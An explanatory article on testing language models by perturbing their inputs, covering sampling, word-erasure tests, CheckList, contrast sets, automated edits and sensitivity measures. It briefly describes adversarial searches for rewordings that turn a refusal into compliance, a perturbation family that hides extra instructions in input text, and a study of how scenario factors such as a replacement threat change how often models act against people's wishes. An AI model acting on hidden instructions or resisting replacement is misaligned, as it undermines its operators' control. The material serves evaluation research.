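# Testing Language Models by Changing Their Input

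## What it is to test a language model by changing its input

A language model is a program that takes text and predicts what comes next. Researchers can study a model by changing its input and recording how its output changes. The deliberate change is called a perturbation, and a test that compares the model's outputs on the original and changed inputs is called a perturbation-based probe. Researchers use these tests to check whether a model's answers depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, and whether they respond to things that should, such as a "not" in the middle of a sentence. The tests don't require access to the model's internals, so they work even on commercial systems whose makers keep those private.

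### Tokens, probabilities and samples

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The text it starts from is the prompt. In a chat product, the prompt usually begins with a standing set of instructions from the developer, called the system prompt, followed by the user's own words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reports that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long. Someone who tests such a product through its ordinary interface may therefore be changing only a small part of the model's input.

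The model uses the prompt to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, which form the next-token probability distribution. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that", which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one.

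There are different ways to pick. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same model and the same prompt yield the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how adventurous the draw is by dividing each logit u before the conversion:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, and at 10 the four words are nearly equally likely.

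When a language model samples its output, the same prompt can yield different answers, so a difference between the answers to two different prompts may be due to chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore argue that comparing one answer to each prompt is not enough. They draw many answers to the original prompt and measure how much those answers differ from each other. They then test whether answers to the changed prompt differ from the original answers by more than that.

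Testers vary in how much of this machinery they can see. A tester with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs, but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output). Generous black-box access includes the next-token probabilities and control of the temperature, but many current services offer less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and two related sampling settings, and the service rejects some values. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* says that the available settings differ by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate working before they answer. In a developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes an OpenAI error message stating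 that token probabilities are not available for reasoning models, though the same user still got some from GPT-5.1.

Reasoning models add another difficulty, which no setting would fix. The probability of "yes" at the moment of answering depends on the reasoning the model has just produced, which differs from run to run. A tester who wants the overall probability of a "yes" has to run the model many times and count how often it gives that answer.

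### The four steps

A perturbation-based probe consists of choosing an input, choosing a change, running the model on both versions, and comparing the outputs. Suppose a shop uses a language model to handle refunds. The tester picks this input: "A customer bought a kettle 20 days ago and wants a refund. The shop accepts returns for 30 days. Should it refund her? Answer yes or no." The change is to replace "her" with "him". The correct answer is "yes" either way. The tester runs both versions with the same system prompt and the same settings, and finds that the probability of "yes" is 0.90 for the original and 0.84 for the changed version. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

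The tester's result now depends on how the two versions are compared. Under greedy decoding, the model answers "yes" to both, so the tester sees no effect. If the tester sees only text and samples each version 100 times, the expected counts are 90 and 84 "yes" answers, but two prompts with identical probabilities would produce a gap at least that wide roughly one time in four. The gap also depends on temperature. If "yes" and "no" are the only likely tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 moves the two probabilities to about 0.99 and 0.96, which shrinks the gap from six percentage points to about two, although the logits do not change.

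Sensitivity is how much a model's output changes under a stated kind of perturbation, as measured in a stated way. Saying only that a model "is sensitive to gender" leaves out both the kind of perturbation and the measure.

The design is strong because it is an experiment. The tester chooses how the two inputs differ and keeps the rest of the text and the settings fixed. Any difference in the output beyond random variation is therefore an effect of the edit. Observing that a model refuses more refunds to men would support a much weaker conclusion, since the men might have sent different requests.

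### From covered images to erased words

The method came to language from computer vision. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) trained a network to sort photographs into 1,000 classes and tested whether it located the object in a picture or relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability the network gave the correct class at each position. With a photograph of a Pomeranian, that probability fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and if a ball was still in view, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

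*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) classifies the technique as one of the "input modification methods", which change the input and measure the effect on the output or the intermediate layers. It also mentions a variant that covers part of the image with random pixels instead of plain grey. The choice of fill matters because the network responds to the grey as well as to the missing dog.

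Researchers can cover part of an image with a grey square, but text has no equivalent, so Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) deleted words in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They trained three networks to grade the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. They scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct grade (the logarithm of the probability that the network gave it) when the word was deleted, averaged over the test examples that contained the word. "Greatest" scored 9.46 in the most accurate network, 5.59 in the next and 0.74 in the least accurate, so the better networks relied more on words that carry sentiment.

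Some words had negative scores, meaning the network did better when they were deleted. One was "best", in a line advising viewers that the best way to enjoy the film was to lower their expectations. The network had evidently treated the word as praise. The deletion test exposed this error, and researchers still commonly use it to find errors.

Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would change a network's decision. They could not try every combination, because a review of 120 words, the average length in their collection of hotel reviews, has more than 10³⁶ subsets. Instead, they trained a second network to choose which words to delete, and rewarded it for changing the decision with as few deletions as possible. It tended to choose phrases about the aspect of the hotel being judged, such as the rooms or the service.

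These were small networks built to produce a single label. Other methods, such as LIME and those based on Shapley values, built more elaborate scores from many removals at once. Large language models then made more tests possible, because a prompt can describe almost any task. Jurafsky and Martin explain that one can classify a sentence's sentiment by asking a model for it and checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more probable next token. This requires no special classifier, and a tester can change the instructions, the examples and the layout as easily as the sentence itself.

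### What the method is not

In research on the insides of neural networks, the word "probe" usually refers to a different technique. Researchers train a small model, called a probing classifier, on the activations of a larger one to find out what information those activations hold. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys a long line of this work, including a finding that a simple linear transformation can recover the grammatical tree of a sentence from the word representations of the language model BERT. This shows that the representations contain the information, but not that the model's output depends on it.

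The information that is easiest to detect inside a network may not be the information that most affects its output. Zeiler and Fergus tested an image classifier on a photograph of a car with writing on it. The strongest feature in the network's upper layers responded to the writing, but the classification was most sensitive to the wheel. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), also on image classifiers, describes the reverse case. After researchers edit a representation so that a linear probe can hardly detect an attribute, the attribute may still affect the decision, for instance because the network encodes it nonlinearly. A perturbation-based probe measures the effect on the output directly, but does not show where in the network the information is located.

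Activation patching is more similar to testing a model by changing its input. A researcher runs the model on one input and stores some of its activations, then runs it on a second input and overwrites the corresponding activations with the stored ones. If the output moves towards the output for the first input, the overwritten part of the network carries something that contributes to the difference between the two outputs. As in a perturbation-based probe, the researcher changes something and compares the outputs, but here the change is to the model's internal state, so the researcher needs access to the model's activations and not just its inputs and outputs.

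The same holds for concept erasure, which disables an internal activation to remove information about one concept. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets a strict standard for erasure, requiring that the model lose the behaviour tied to that concept and keep its other behaviours. Li and colleagues both deleted words and set individual hidden units to zero, but only the word deletions count as perturbation-based probes in the sense used here.

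An adversarial attack also changes the input, sometimes with the same edits as a sensitivity test, but attackers and testers choose their edits differently. An attacker searches for an input that makes the model fail, and one success is enough, however many attempts it takes. A tester who wants to measure sensitivity chooses the kind of change in advance and counts every result, including those where the model's behavior didn't change. If an attacker tries a thousand rewordings and finds one that turns a refusal into compliance, the model has a real weakness, but rewording may still typically have little effect.

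The line between these tests and attacks is somewhat blurred. The search by Li and colleagues for the smallest deletion that changes a model's decision resembles an attack, as they acknowledge. They distinguish the two by purpose, saying that adversarial examples expose a model's flaws and are usually poorly suited to interpreting its decisions, while their deletions are meant to show what a decision depends on. That distinction is reasonable, and such a search can explain a single decision. But the search selects edits because they change the decision, so those edits can't show how sensitive the model is in general.

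### Three questions for one test

People use the same comparison of outputs for different purposes. The most modest is to find out whether the output changes. In the refund example, the tester wants to know whether the drop from 0.90 to 0.84 is real and how large it is by a sensible measure. Enough runs will answer both questions for the inputs the tester tried.

A tester may also want to know which part of the input, or which factor, changed the output. Rauba and colleagues show two requests for legal advice with every word shaded by its influence on the answer. In one, the alleged crime has the most influence. In the other, the person's name has a marked influence although it is irrelevant to the advice, and they treat this as a reason to investigate further. Their caution is justified because, in the refund example, replacing "kettle" with "toaster" might change the probability as much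 as replacing "her" with "him", and then the result would have little to do with gender.

The hardest thing to establish is why the model responded as it did. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes from a research group that studies the internals of neural networks, explains that scoring the parts of an input indicates what a model used, but that studying the processing in between requires other methods. Suppose the effect of "him" is real and larger than that of "toaster". The model may have learned from examples in which shops refunded women more often. It may associate male customers with some other trait, such as a history of disputed claims, that lowers the chance of a refund. Or "refund him" may be a rarer phrase than "refund her" in its training text. Each of these would produce the same fall from 0.90 to 0.84, and running the same pair of prompts another thousand times would not tell them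 apart. The tester would need to try new inputs on which the explanations predict different answers, or examine the model's internals.

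## Kinds of input change, and what each should leave the same

Replacing "her" with "him" is only one way to change the refund question. The table below applies eight kinds of change to it, with invented examples. The tester has to decide what each change should alter and what it should leave the same, because the same output can be right after one edit and wrong after another. For example, "no" is correct if the customer in the edited question bought the kettle 40 days ago, but wrong if the only edit is misspelling "refund" as "refnud".

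| Kind of change | The refund question afterwards | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting or masking words | "bought a kettle ___ days ago" | One piece of information disappears | The rest of the text, though the question may no longer have an answer |
| Replacing words with sampled alternatives | "bought a kettle 12 days ago" | One detail becomes another that fits the sentence | Grammar and naturalness, and the answer if the new detail allows it |
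| Typing errors | "wants a refnud" | Spelling | Meaning and answer |
| Layout and punctuation | Each sentence on its own line | Spacing, line breaks, punctuation marks | Words, meaning and answer |
| Paraphrase | "A shopper purchased a kettle 20 days ago and would like her money back" | Wording and sentence structure | Facts and answer |
| Reordering | The returns policy comes before the purchase | Order | Facts and answer |
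| Adding irrelevant text | "The kettle is blue." | Length and incidental detail | Every fact that bears on the answer |
| Swapping one named factor | "Should it refund him?" | The customer's gender | Everything else, including the answer |

Deleting or masking a word removes information, so there is often no correct answer to check the output against. Testers instead use these edits to measure how much the output changes without the word, as Li and colleagues did with film reviews. The gap also makes the text unnatural, and the model may react to that. Sampled replacement fills the gap with a word drawn from a language model's suggestions of words that fit. However, the new word brings its own meaning, which can change the correct answer. For example, the refund is valid if the replacement is "12 days" but not if it is "45 days".

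Meaning-preserving perturbations, such as typing errors, layout changes, paraphrases and reorderings, should not change the right answer. Neither should irrelevant additions, if they really are irrelevant. Adding "the kettle is blue" to a message to a shop is safe, but adding "the kettle has been used" might matter to the shop. A targeted perturbation should change one specified factor, such as gender, and nothing else. This is hard because a new name or pronoun can suggest more than a new gender.

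The right response also depends on the task. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, built fourteen kinds of character and word edits, and warned that edits to whole words may change the meaning, so someone has to check the results. One of their examples inserts "not" into "What planet is known as the 'red' planet?", which makes the original answer wrong. But the models in that experiment only had to identify the type of question, which stays the same because the answer is still a planet.

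### Invariance and directional tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a black-box method that gave testers a standard way to state what they expect from a model. It borrows from software engineering the idea of checking how two outputs relate to each other. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not affect the answer, and the model fails if its answer changes. In a directional test, the tester predicts how the output should change, and the model fails if the output doesn't match the prediction. Neither test requires knowing the right answer to the original input, so testers can use unlabelled text.

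Ribeiro and colleagues tried two kinds of change on commercial systems that rated the sentiment of tweets to airlines. Changing a place name, such as "Cuba" to "Canada", should not change the sentiment, but Google's system failed this invariance test in 20.8% of cases. Adding a negative phrase, such as "You are lame.", should not make a tweet more positive, but the same system's sentiment score rose by more than their tolerance of 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

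The same edit can serve for either test, as in a second task, where the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. If the tester changes a person's name in both questions, the verdict should stay the same. If the tester changes the name in only one, the questions now concern different people and the model should say they are not duplicates. The language model BERT, trained for this task, wrongly changed its verdict in 11.8% of the first tests and wrongly called the questions duplicates in 35.1% of the second.

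Passing an invariance test is weak evidence by itself, because a model that answered "yes" to everything would pass every such test. It would also pass the test with the negative phrases, which only requires that the score not go up. CheckList therefore includes a third type of test, which uses simple examples with known answers. Later works applied the approach to large language models. For example, *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's perturbations to models that learn a task from their prompt.

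### Small edits that change the right answer

In the same year, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed that the experts who build a test should also edit its questions by hand, usually so that the right answer changes. The edited versions of one original form a contrast set. For example, "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" means that she was picked first. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order.

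Small edits that change the correct answer are meant to catch models that rely on shortcuts. Gardner and colleagues cite a dataset in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur there when the answer is yes, so a model can do well by noticing them. An ordinary test set has the same pattern, so the shortcut works there too. A small edit changes the correct answer but leaves most of these words in place, so a model that relies on them will tend to repeat its old answer.

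"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" introduced contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models did worse on all of them. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edits were not much harder for humans on that task. On a reading task called Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1.

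Gardner and colleagues also measured how often a model got the original and every edit in its set right, which they call contrast consistency. One of the lowest scores was 17.3%, for a program that analyses sentence structure. In "demanded talks with local US commanders", for instance, the last four words describe the talks, but in "demanded talks with great urgency", the last three describe the demanding. The program almost always gave both sentences the same structure. A high score would prove less than this low one, because the experts cannot write every possible edit, and the model may fail on those they left out.

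### Automatic search for the edit

Writing edits by hand takes time, and people miss some of them. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) automated this by choosing the desired output first, then searching for a small edit that produced it. In one example, the writer of a letter promises to meet Ann at the train station, and the model being tested answers that Ann will travel by train. MiCE edits the letter so that the writer will meet her "at your home on foot", and the model's answer changes to "on foot".

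MiCE uses a second language model as an editor. The researchers first hide the words that most affect the original model's decision and train the editor to restore them from the remaining text and the label, so it learns which wording goes with which label. They then give the editor the label they want the original model to choose and have it fill the gaps. The program tries hiding different shares of the words, from 0% to 55%, keeps the most promising versions, and stops when one changes the decision.

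This worked for 91.5% to 100% of inputs, depending on the task and the training labels. The edits changed about 17% of the words in film reviews and a third of those in reading passages, so "minimal" means the smallest edit the search found. MiCE chooses which words to hide by using gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the model's internal representation of each word. A tester with only black-box access cannot compute these gradients.

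Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-2 to produce many small edits of a sentence without aiming for a flip. Testers can ask the resulting system, *Polyjuice*, for one of eight kinds of edit, such as negation, deletion or a changed quantity, and can mark where the change should go. Given "It is great for kids", Polyjuice can produce "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one", the second of which human editors might not think of.

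Polyjuice edits sentences automatically but does not determine the right answer for each edit, so Wu and colleagues asked crowd workers to decide. Between 40% and 63% of the edits, depending on the task, had the same right answer as the original.

A tester can also ask a chat model to propose the edit that would change its own decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models, which predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four facts. The researchers ran the models on every combination of those facts, so they knew the smallest edit that would work. On the income task, 97% of the models' proposals flipped the decision, but proposals were often much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3, for example, chose the maximum size and number of rooms and floors in 46% of cases when asked to alter a house so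 that it would predict a price above $1.5 million. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, only 36% of the income proposals flipped the decision, so a tester still has to run a proposed edit to check that it works.

### A catalogue of 68 perturbations

Many meaning-preserving edits are now available in software. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM Research tool that offers 68 perturbations in 11 families and applies one at a time. The tool is meant to make studies comparable, since "typos" can mean different things in different studies. For example, Moradi and Samwald alter a character in a randomly selected word, whereas *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) by default gives every word an even chance of a typo.

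One of the 11 families returns the text unchanged, as a baseline. Others alter words, characters, layout, or conventions such as date formats and quotation marks. The padding family adds spaces, line breaks or quotation marks at the beginning and end, and the context family puts an emotional appeal before the question. Two more paraphrase the text or reframe the task, for instance by adding a double negative. Of the last two, one rewrites the templates developers use to specify structured output, and the other hides extra instructions in the text. Tran marks the hidden instructions as unsuitable for ordinary robustness tests because they change the task. The catalogue therefore consists mainly of invariance tests.

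Tran calls padding the most disruptive family in practice but gives no figures. Romanou and colleagues tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the accuracy lost to the worst edit of each kind. Their results support Tran's claim only in part, because the most disruptive family varied by model. The six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lost an average of 11.3 points to padding and 8.2 to word edits, but padding was the worst kind for only three of them. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to word edits and 1.9 to padding, and GPT-5 lost 9.3 and 0.8 respectively.

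### Does the meaning really stay the same?

Putting quotation marks around a question clearly doesn't change its meaning. Other edits are less clear-cut, and Tran uses a different standard from Romanou's team. Tran had a language model judge whether the original and edited texts meant the same thing. Padding and layout changes always passed, word edits passed 74% of the time, and all edits meant to preserve meaning passed 67% of the time on average. These figures are rough because the test used only six original texts. The judge also made at least one doubtful decision, accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

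Romanou and colleagues checked whether each edited question kept the same right answer and still contained the information needed to reach it. A model judge found only five failures among 2,400 examples of the four riskiest kinds of word edit. These failures came from damage to crucial words, such as splitting "greater than" or deleting "of" from a statement about quantities. An emotional appeal before a quiz question also meets this standard because it doesn't change the answer, but Tran's judge often treated such an opening as a change of message.

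The answer-based standard works well for quizzes, where someone has already written down the right answer, but it is harder to apply to medical notes. Suppose a scan report reads "findings may represent early pneumonia", and a paraphrase shortens this to "findings represent early pneumonia". A model asked which disease the report mentions should give the same answer for both versions, but the missing "may" could reasonably matter if the question is whether to begin treatment. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), which compares AI-drafted notes with the versions clinicians finally approved, explains that such hedges often reflect the provisional nature of clinical reasoning.

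A tester may remove a hedge without intending to. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) reports that language models changed how certain clinical text sounded when they rewrote it, even when instructed to preserve the uncertainty. Anyone who uses a language model to paraphrase medical notes may therefore be changing the evidence as well as the wording.

Tone raises a similar problem. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) treats tone as a matter of style, separate from clinical content, and finds that language models alter their treatment recommendations more than clinicians do. But clinicians may not ignore tone entirely. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), they were steady when gender cues changed, but they correctly judged whether a patient needed further resources 84.5% of the time with colourful language, against 92.1% at baseline. The two figures come from partly different sets of cases, so tone may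 not explain the whole gap. If it does explain some of it, the clinicians may have been distracted by style, or they may have learned something from the way the patient wrote. A tester who expects a model's answer to stay the same is assuming that the clinicians were distracted.

A paraphrase can also keep every fact but shift the emphasis. "The film is slow but moving" and "The film is moving but slow" make the same two claims. A model asked whether the reviewer found the film slow should answer "yes" to both, so the reordering is an invariance test for that question. If the model instead has to rate how much the reviewer liked the film, the reordering is a directional test, because the second version should probably score lower.

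The tester therefore has to judge what should happen after an edit, and should do so before running the model. Someone who sees the outputs first can explain away any unwelcome result, by saying that the paraphrase wasn't faithful if the output changed or that the edit was trivial if it didn't. Gardner and colleagues recommend that the makers of a new dataset publish contrast sets with it, so that they decide beforehand what results would satisfy them. They also warn that looking at a model's outputs while writing the edits biases the edits towards that model's quirks. In the pneumonia example, a tester who believes that "may" matters would predict that removing it makes the model more likely to recommend treatment, and would count no change as a failure.

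## Measuring how much the output changed

Suppose an edit to a yes-or-no question lowers the probability that a model answers "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that the flip rate, the most common measure of change, can miss a real shift. The table below applies five measures to this example. P is the model's probability distribution over possible answers to the original prompt, Q is its distribution for the changed prompt, and y is one answer.

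| Measure | Formula | "Yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Share of inputs whose final answer changes | 0 |
| Difference in log-probability | log Q(y) − log P(y) | −0.11 for "yes", +1.10 for "no" |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence | KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)] | 0.051 nats |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) | ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q) | 0.021 bits |
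| Odds ratio | [Q(y) / (1 − Q(y))] ÷ [P(y) / (1 − P(y))] | 0.30 (odds fall from 19:1 to about 5.7:1) |

Nats and bits are units of the same quantity. Natural logarithms give a result in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

### What each measure misses

The flip rate requires only the model's final answers, so a tester can compute it with very limited black-box access. In this example it is 0 because "yes" is still the more probable answer. A small fall in the probability of "yes", from 0.51 to 0.49, would count as a flip. The flip rate therefore depends heavily on how often the top two answers were almost equally probable before the input was changed.

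The difference in log-probability, which Li and colleagues used to score deleted words, detects small shifts but measures only one answer. In the example, "yes" lost about a tenth of its probability while that of "no" tripled, so the change looks small or large depending on which answer the tester chose.

KL divergence averages the differences in log-probability across all the answers, weighted by their original probabilities. If changing the prompt lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85 and raises "no" from 0.05 to 0.15, "yes" contributes 0.95 × log(0.95/0.85), or 0.106, and "no" contributes 0.05 × log(0.05/0.15), or −0.055, for a total of 0.051. Swapping the two prompts gives 0.070 instead, so a tester has to state which one came first. The divergence is infinite if an answer has zero probability under the changed prompt but not under the original.

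JSD avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, which here is 0.90 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no". It is the same in either direction and lies between 0 and 1 bit. But this means it is 0.021 bits whether the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85 or rises from 0.85 to 0.95. An edit that helps half the customers and hurts the other half can therefore have the same average JSD as one that hurts them all. Both divergences also require the model's probabilities, or estimates of them from many sampled answers.

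The odds ratio shows the direction of the change. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, argue for it in *Propensity Inference*, which measures how features of a scenario affect the rate at which models do things that people would disapprove of. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 5.2 (from 1:99 to 5:95) and the second by only 1.17. Rises from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% all roughly double the odds.

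This lets researchers describe a factor's effect with one number across scenarios that have very different starting rates. Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 factors at random, such as whether the scenario threatened to replace the model, and fitted a logistic regression:

P(action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

Here b sets the starting rate, and each c is how much a factor F adds to the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds).

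An odds ratio does not show how many decisions changed. A rise from 1 to 5 in 10,000 multiplies the odds by about five but adds only 0.04 percentage points. A shop that wants to know how many customers lost a refund needs the change in percentage points. Odds ratios for rare events are also unreliable in small tests. An answer with a 1% rate would be expected only once in 100 runs, and if it doesn't occur, the ratio has no finite value.

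The choice of measure can decide whether an effect looks important. Yang and colleagues asked the open-weight model Qwen3-32B whether each of 4,472 biographies described a professor or a nurse, and then swapped the gendered words. They estimated the average shift, β, from this regression:

Δᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

Δᵢ is the change in the log-odds of "professor" for biography i, dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and εᵢ is the remaining variation. A swap to female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. The swaps changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases that changed a similar amount of text. The bias is real, but the model was so confident about most biographies in this task that a shift of 0.5 would change its answer only in close cases.

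### Two indices for many versions of a prompt

Testers often have a dozen or more rewordings of the same question and want a single number for how much the output changed across all of them. Two groups proposed such indices in 2024, both for input changes that preserve meaning.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024) start from the idea, in *POSIX*, that a model which is not sensitive to wording should be about equally likely to give a particular response whichever version of the prompt it receives. For N versions x₁ to x_N of a prompt and the responses y₁ to y_N that the model gave to them, they define

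ψ = 1 / (N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / Lⱼ) × | log [P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ)] |

where Lⱼ is the number of tokens in response yⱼ. Dividing by length makes short and long responses comparable. POSIX is the average of ψ over all the questions in a test.

If the model answers "yes" to both versions in the running example, ψ is 0.11. If it samples "no" for the changed version, ψ is 0.60, even though the model's probabilities are the same in both cases. For Llama-2-7b on a multiple-choice test, Chatterjee and colleagues report a POSIX of 0.083 for spelling errors and 1.12 for template changes. With natural logarithms, 1.12 means that the probability of each token typically changes by a factor of about three.

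POSIX is calculated without using the correct answer. Chatterjee and colleagues chose this because measures based on accuracy cannot distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time. But POSIX can be high when responses say the same thing in different words, and calculating it requires token probabilities.

PromptSensiScore, or PSS, which Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ProSA*, compares how good the responses are. For each question, it averages the difference in score over every pair of prompts:

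S = Σ |Y(pᵢ) − Y(pⱼ)| / C(n, 2)

Y is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, or a quality score between 0 and 1 for open-ended tasks. C(n, 2) is the number of pairs among the n prompts, and PSS is the average of S over all questions. In the running example, S is 0 because the model gives the same answer to both versions under greedy decoding. If a model answers nine of twelve prompts correctly, the scores differ in 27 of the 66 pairs, and S is 0.41.

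PSS compares scores question by question, so it can detect changes that average accuracy hides. If a model scores 50% with each of two wordings but gets opposite halves of the test right, the averages are identical but PSS is 1. PSS misses a change from one wrong answer to another, which POSIX can detect. Zhuo and colleagues generally treat a PSS below 0.1 as a sign of robustness. With twelve prompts and right-or-wrong scoring, however, the highest possible PSS is 0.55, when the prompts split six to six on every question, so 0.1 is further from perfect stability than it looks.

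### Comparing free text

When a model writes a paragraph, there is no short list of answers over which to compare probabilities. Testers can instead use an embedding model, which converts a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A common way to compare the embeddings e(a) and e(b) of two texts is cosine similarity:

s(a, b) = e(a) · e(b) / (‖e(a)‖ ‖e(b)‖)

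Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance. The distance between "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" should be small. A measure that counted shared phrases would put them further apart.

The result depends on which texts the embedding model places close together. If "You should get a refund" is close to "You should not get a refund", the tester will measure almost no change, even though the advice has reversed on the point that matters to the customer. If the embeddings depend heavily on tone, adding a joke to otherwise identical advice will produce a large measured change.

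### The same prompt, different answers

Sampling complicates these measurements because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. In the running example, running each version once gives different answers 18.5% of the time, but running the changed prompt twice gives different answers 25.5% of the time, because its probabilities are closer to even than the original prompt's.

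Yang and colleagues show how much background variation matters. They asked models whether the patients in 100 cases could manage at home, sampling ten answers to each case with the original gender and ten with the gender changed. The average JSD between the two sets of answers was about 0.02 for both Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Only the larger model's result was statistically significant, because its answers to an unchanged prompt varied less than half as much as the smaller model's. Attributing that result to gender still requires comparing it with the results of control perturbations, which are edits of similar size that don't change gender.

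Distribution-based perturbation analysis, or DBPA, applies the same reasoning to free text. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) set out four steps in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*:

1. The tester samples k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the changed prompt.
2. The tester embeds all the answers and computes two sets of cosine similarities. P₀, the null distribution, compares the original answers with each other and shows how much they vary by chance. P₁ compares each original answer with each answer to the changed prompt.
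3. The effect size, ω, is the JSD between P₀ and P₁.
4. The tester pools all 2k answers, splits them at random into two groups of k and recomputes ω. After B such shuffles, the p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an ω at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

A small p-value means that random regrouping seldom produces a gap as large as the real one. The test has to shuffle the answers rather than their similarity scores, because each answer appears in many pairs, so one odd answer affects many scores at once. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), which presented an earlier version of the method, treated the scores as interchangeable, but the 2025 version shuffles the answers.

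To try the method, Rauba and colleagues put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" before a healthcare question. For GPT-4, the doctor role had an effect size ω of 0.22, which was not significant, and the comedian role had one of 0.32, with a p-value below 0.001. ω can therefore be well above zero when the test finds no significant effect, so it means little without its p-value. The researchers expected all four non-medical roles (a comedian, a child, a reviewer for an AI conference and a robot from the future) to change the answers, but only the comedian and the reviewer did so significantly.

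Whether a result is significant also depends on the embedding model. In another test with eight roles, the results were significant for only three roles with OpenAI's ada-002 embeddings, but for all eight, including the four medical ones, with each of three other embedding models. Telling a model to "act as a doctor" may well change its answers slightly, and some embeddings detect small changes better than others. A non-significant result therefore means only that the test did not detect a change with those samples and embeddings.

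DBPA can also miss a change because it never compares the changed answers with each other. Suppose the original prompt yields "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the changed prompt always yields "yes". About half of the pairs of original answers match, and so do about half of the pairs that combine an original answer with a changed one. P₀ and P₁ are therefore nearly identical, and the test doesn't detect the change.

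### Testing one word at a time

Distribution-based sensitivity analysis, or DBSA, extends this approach to each word of a prompt. Rauba and colleagues used it to shade the words in the requests for legal advice described earlier. For each word, they ask GPT-4 for close synonyms, such as "charged" and "indicted" for "accused", and substitute them one at a time. They sample answers to each version, embed them and compute the energy distance:

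E = 2A − B − C

A is the average distance between an original answer and a changed one, B is the average distance among the original answers, and C is the average distance among the changed answers. Including C removes the blind spot. In the yes-or-no example, E is 0.5 if identical answers are at distance 0 and different ones at distance 1. As before, shuffling gives a p-value. The method then averages E and the p-value over the synonyms and over every place where the word occurs.

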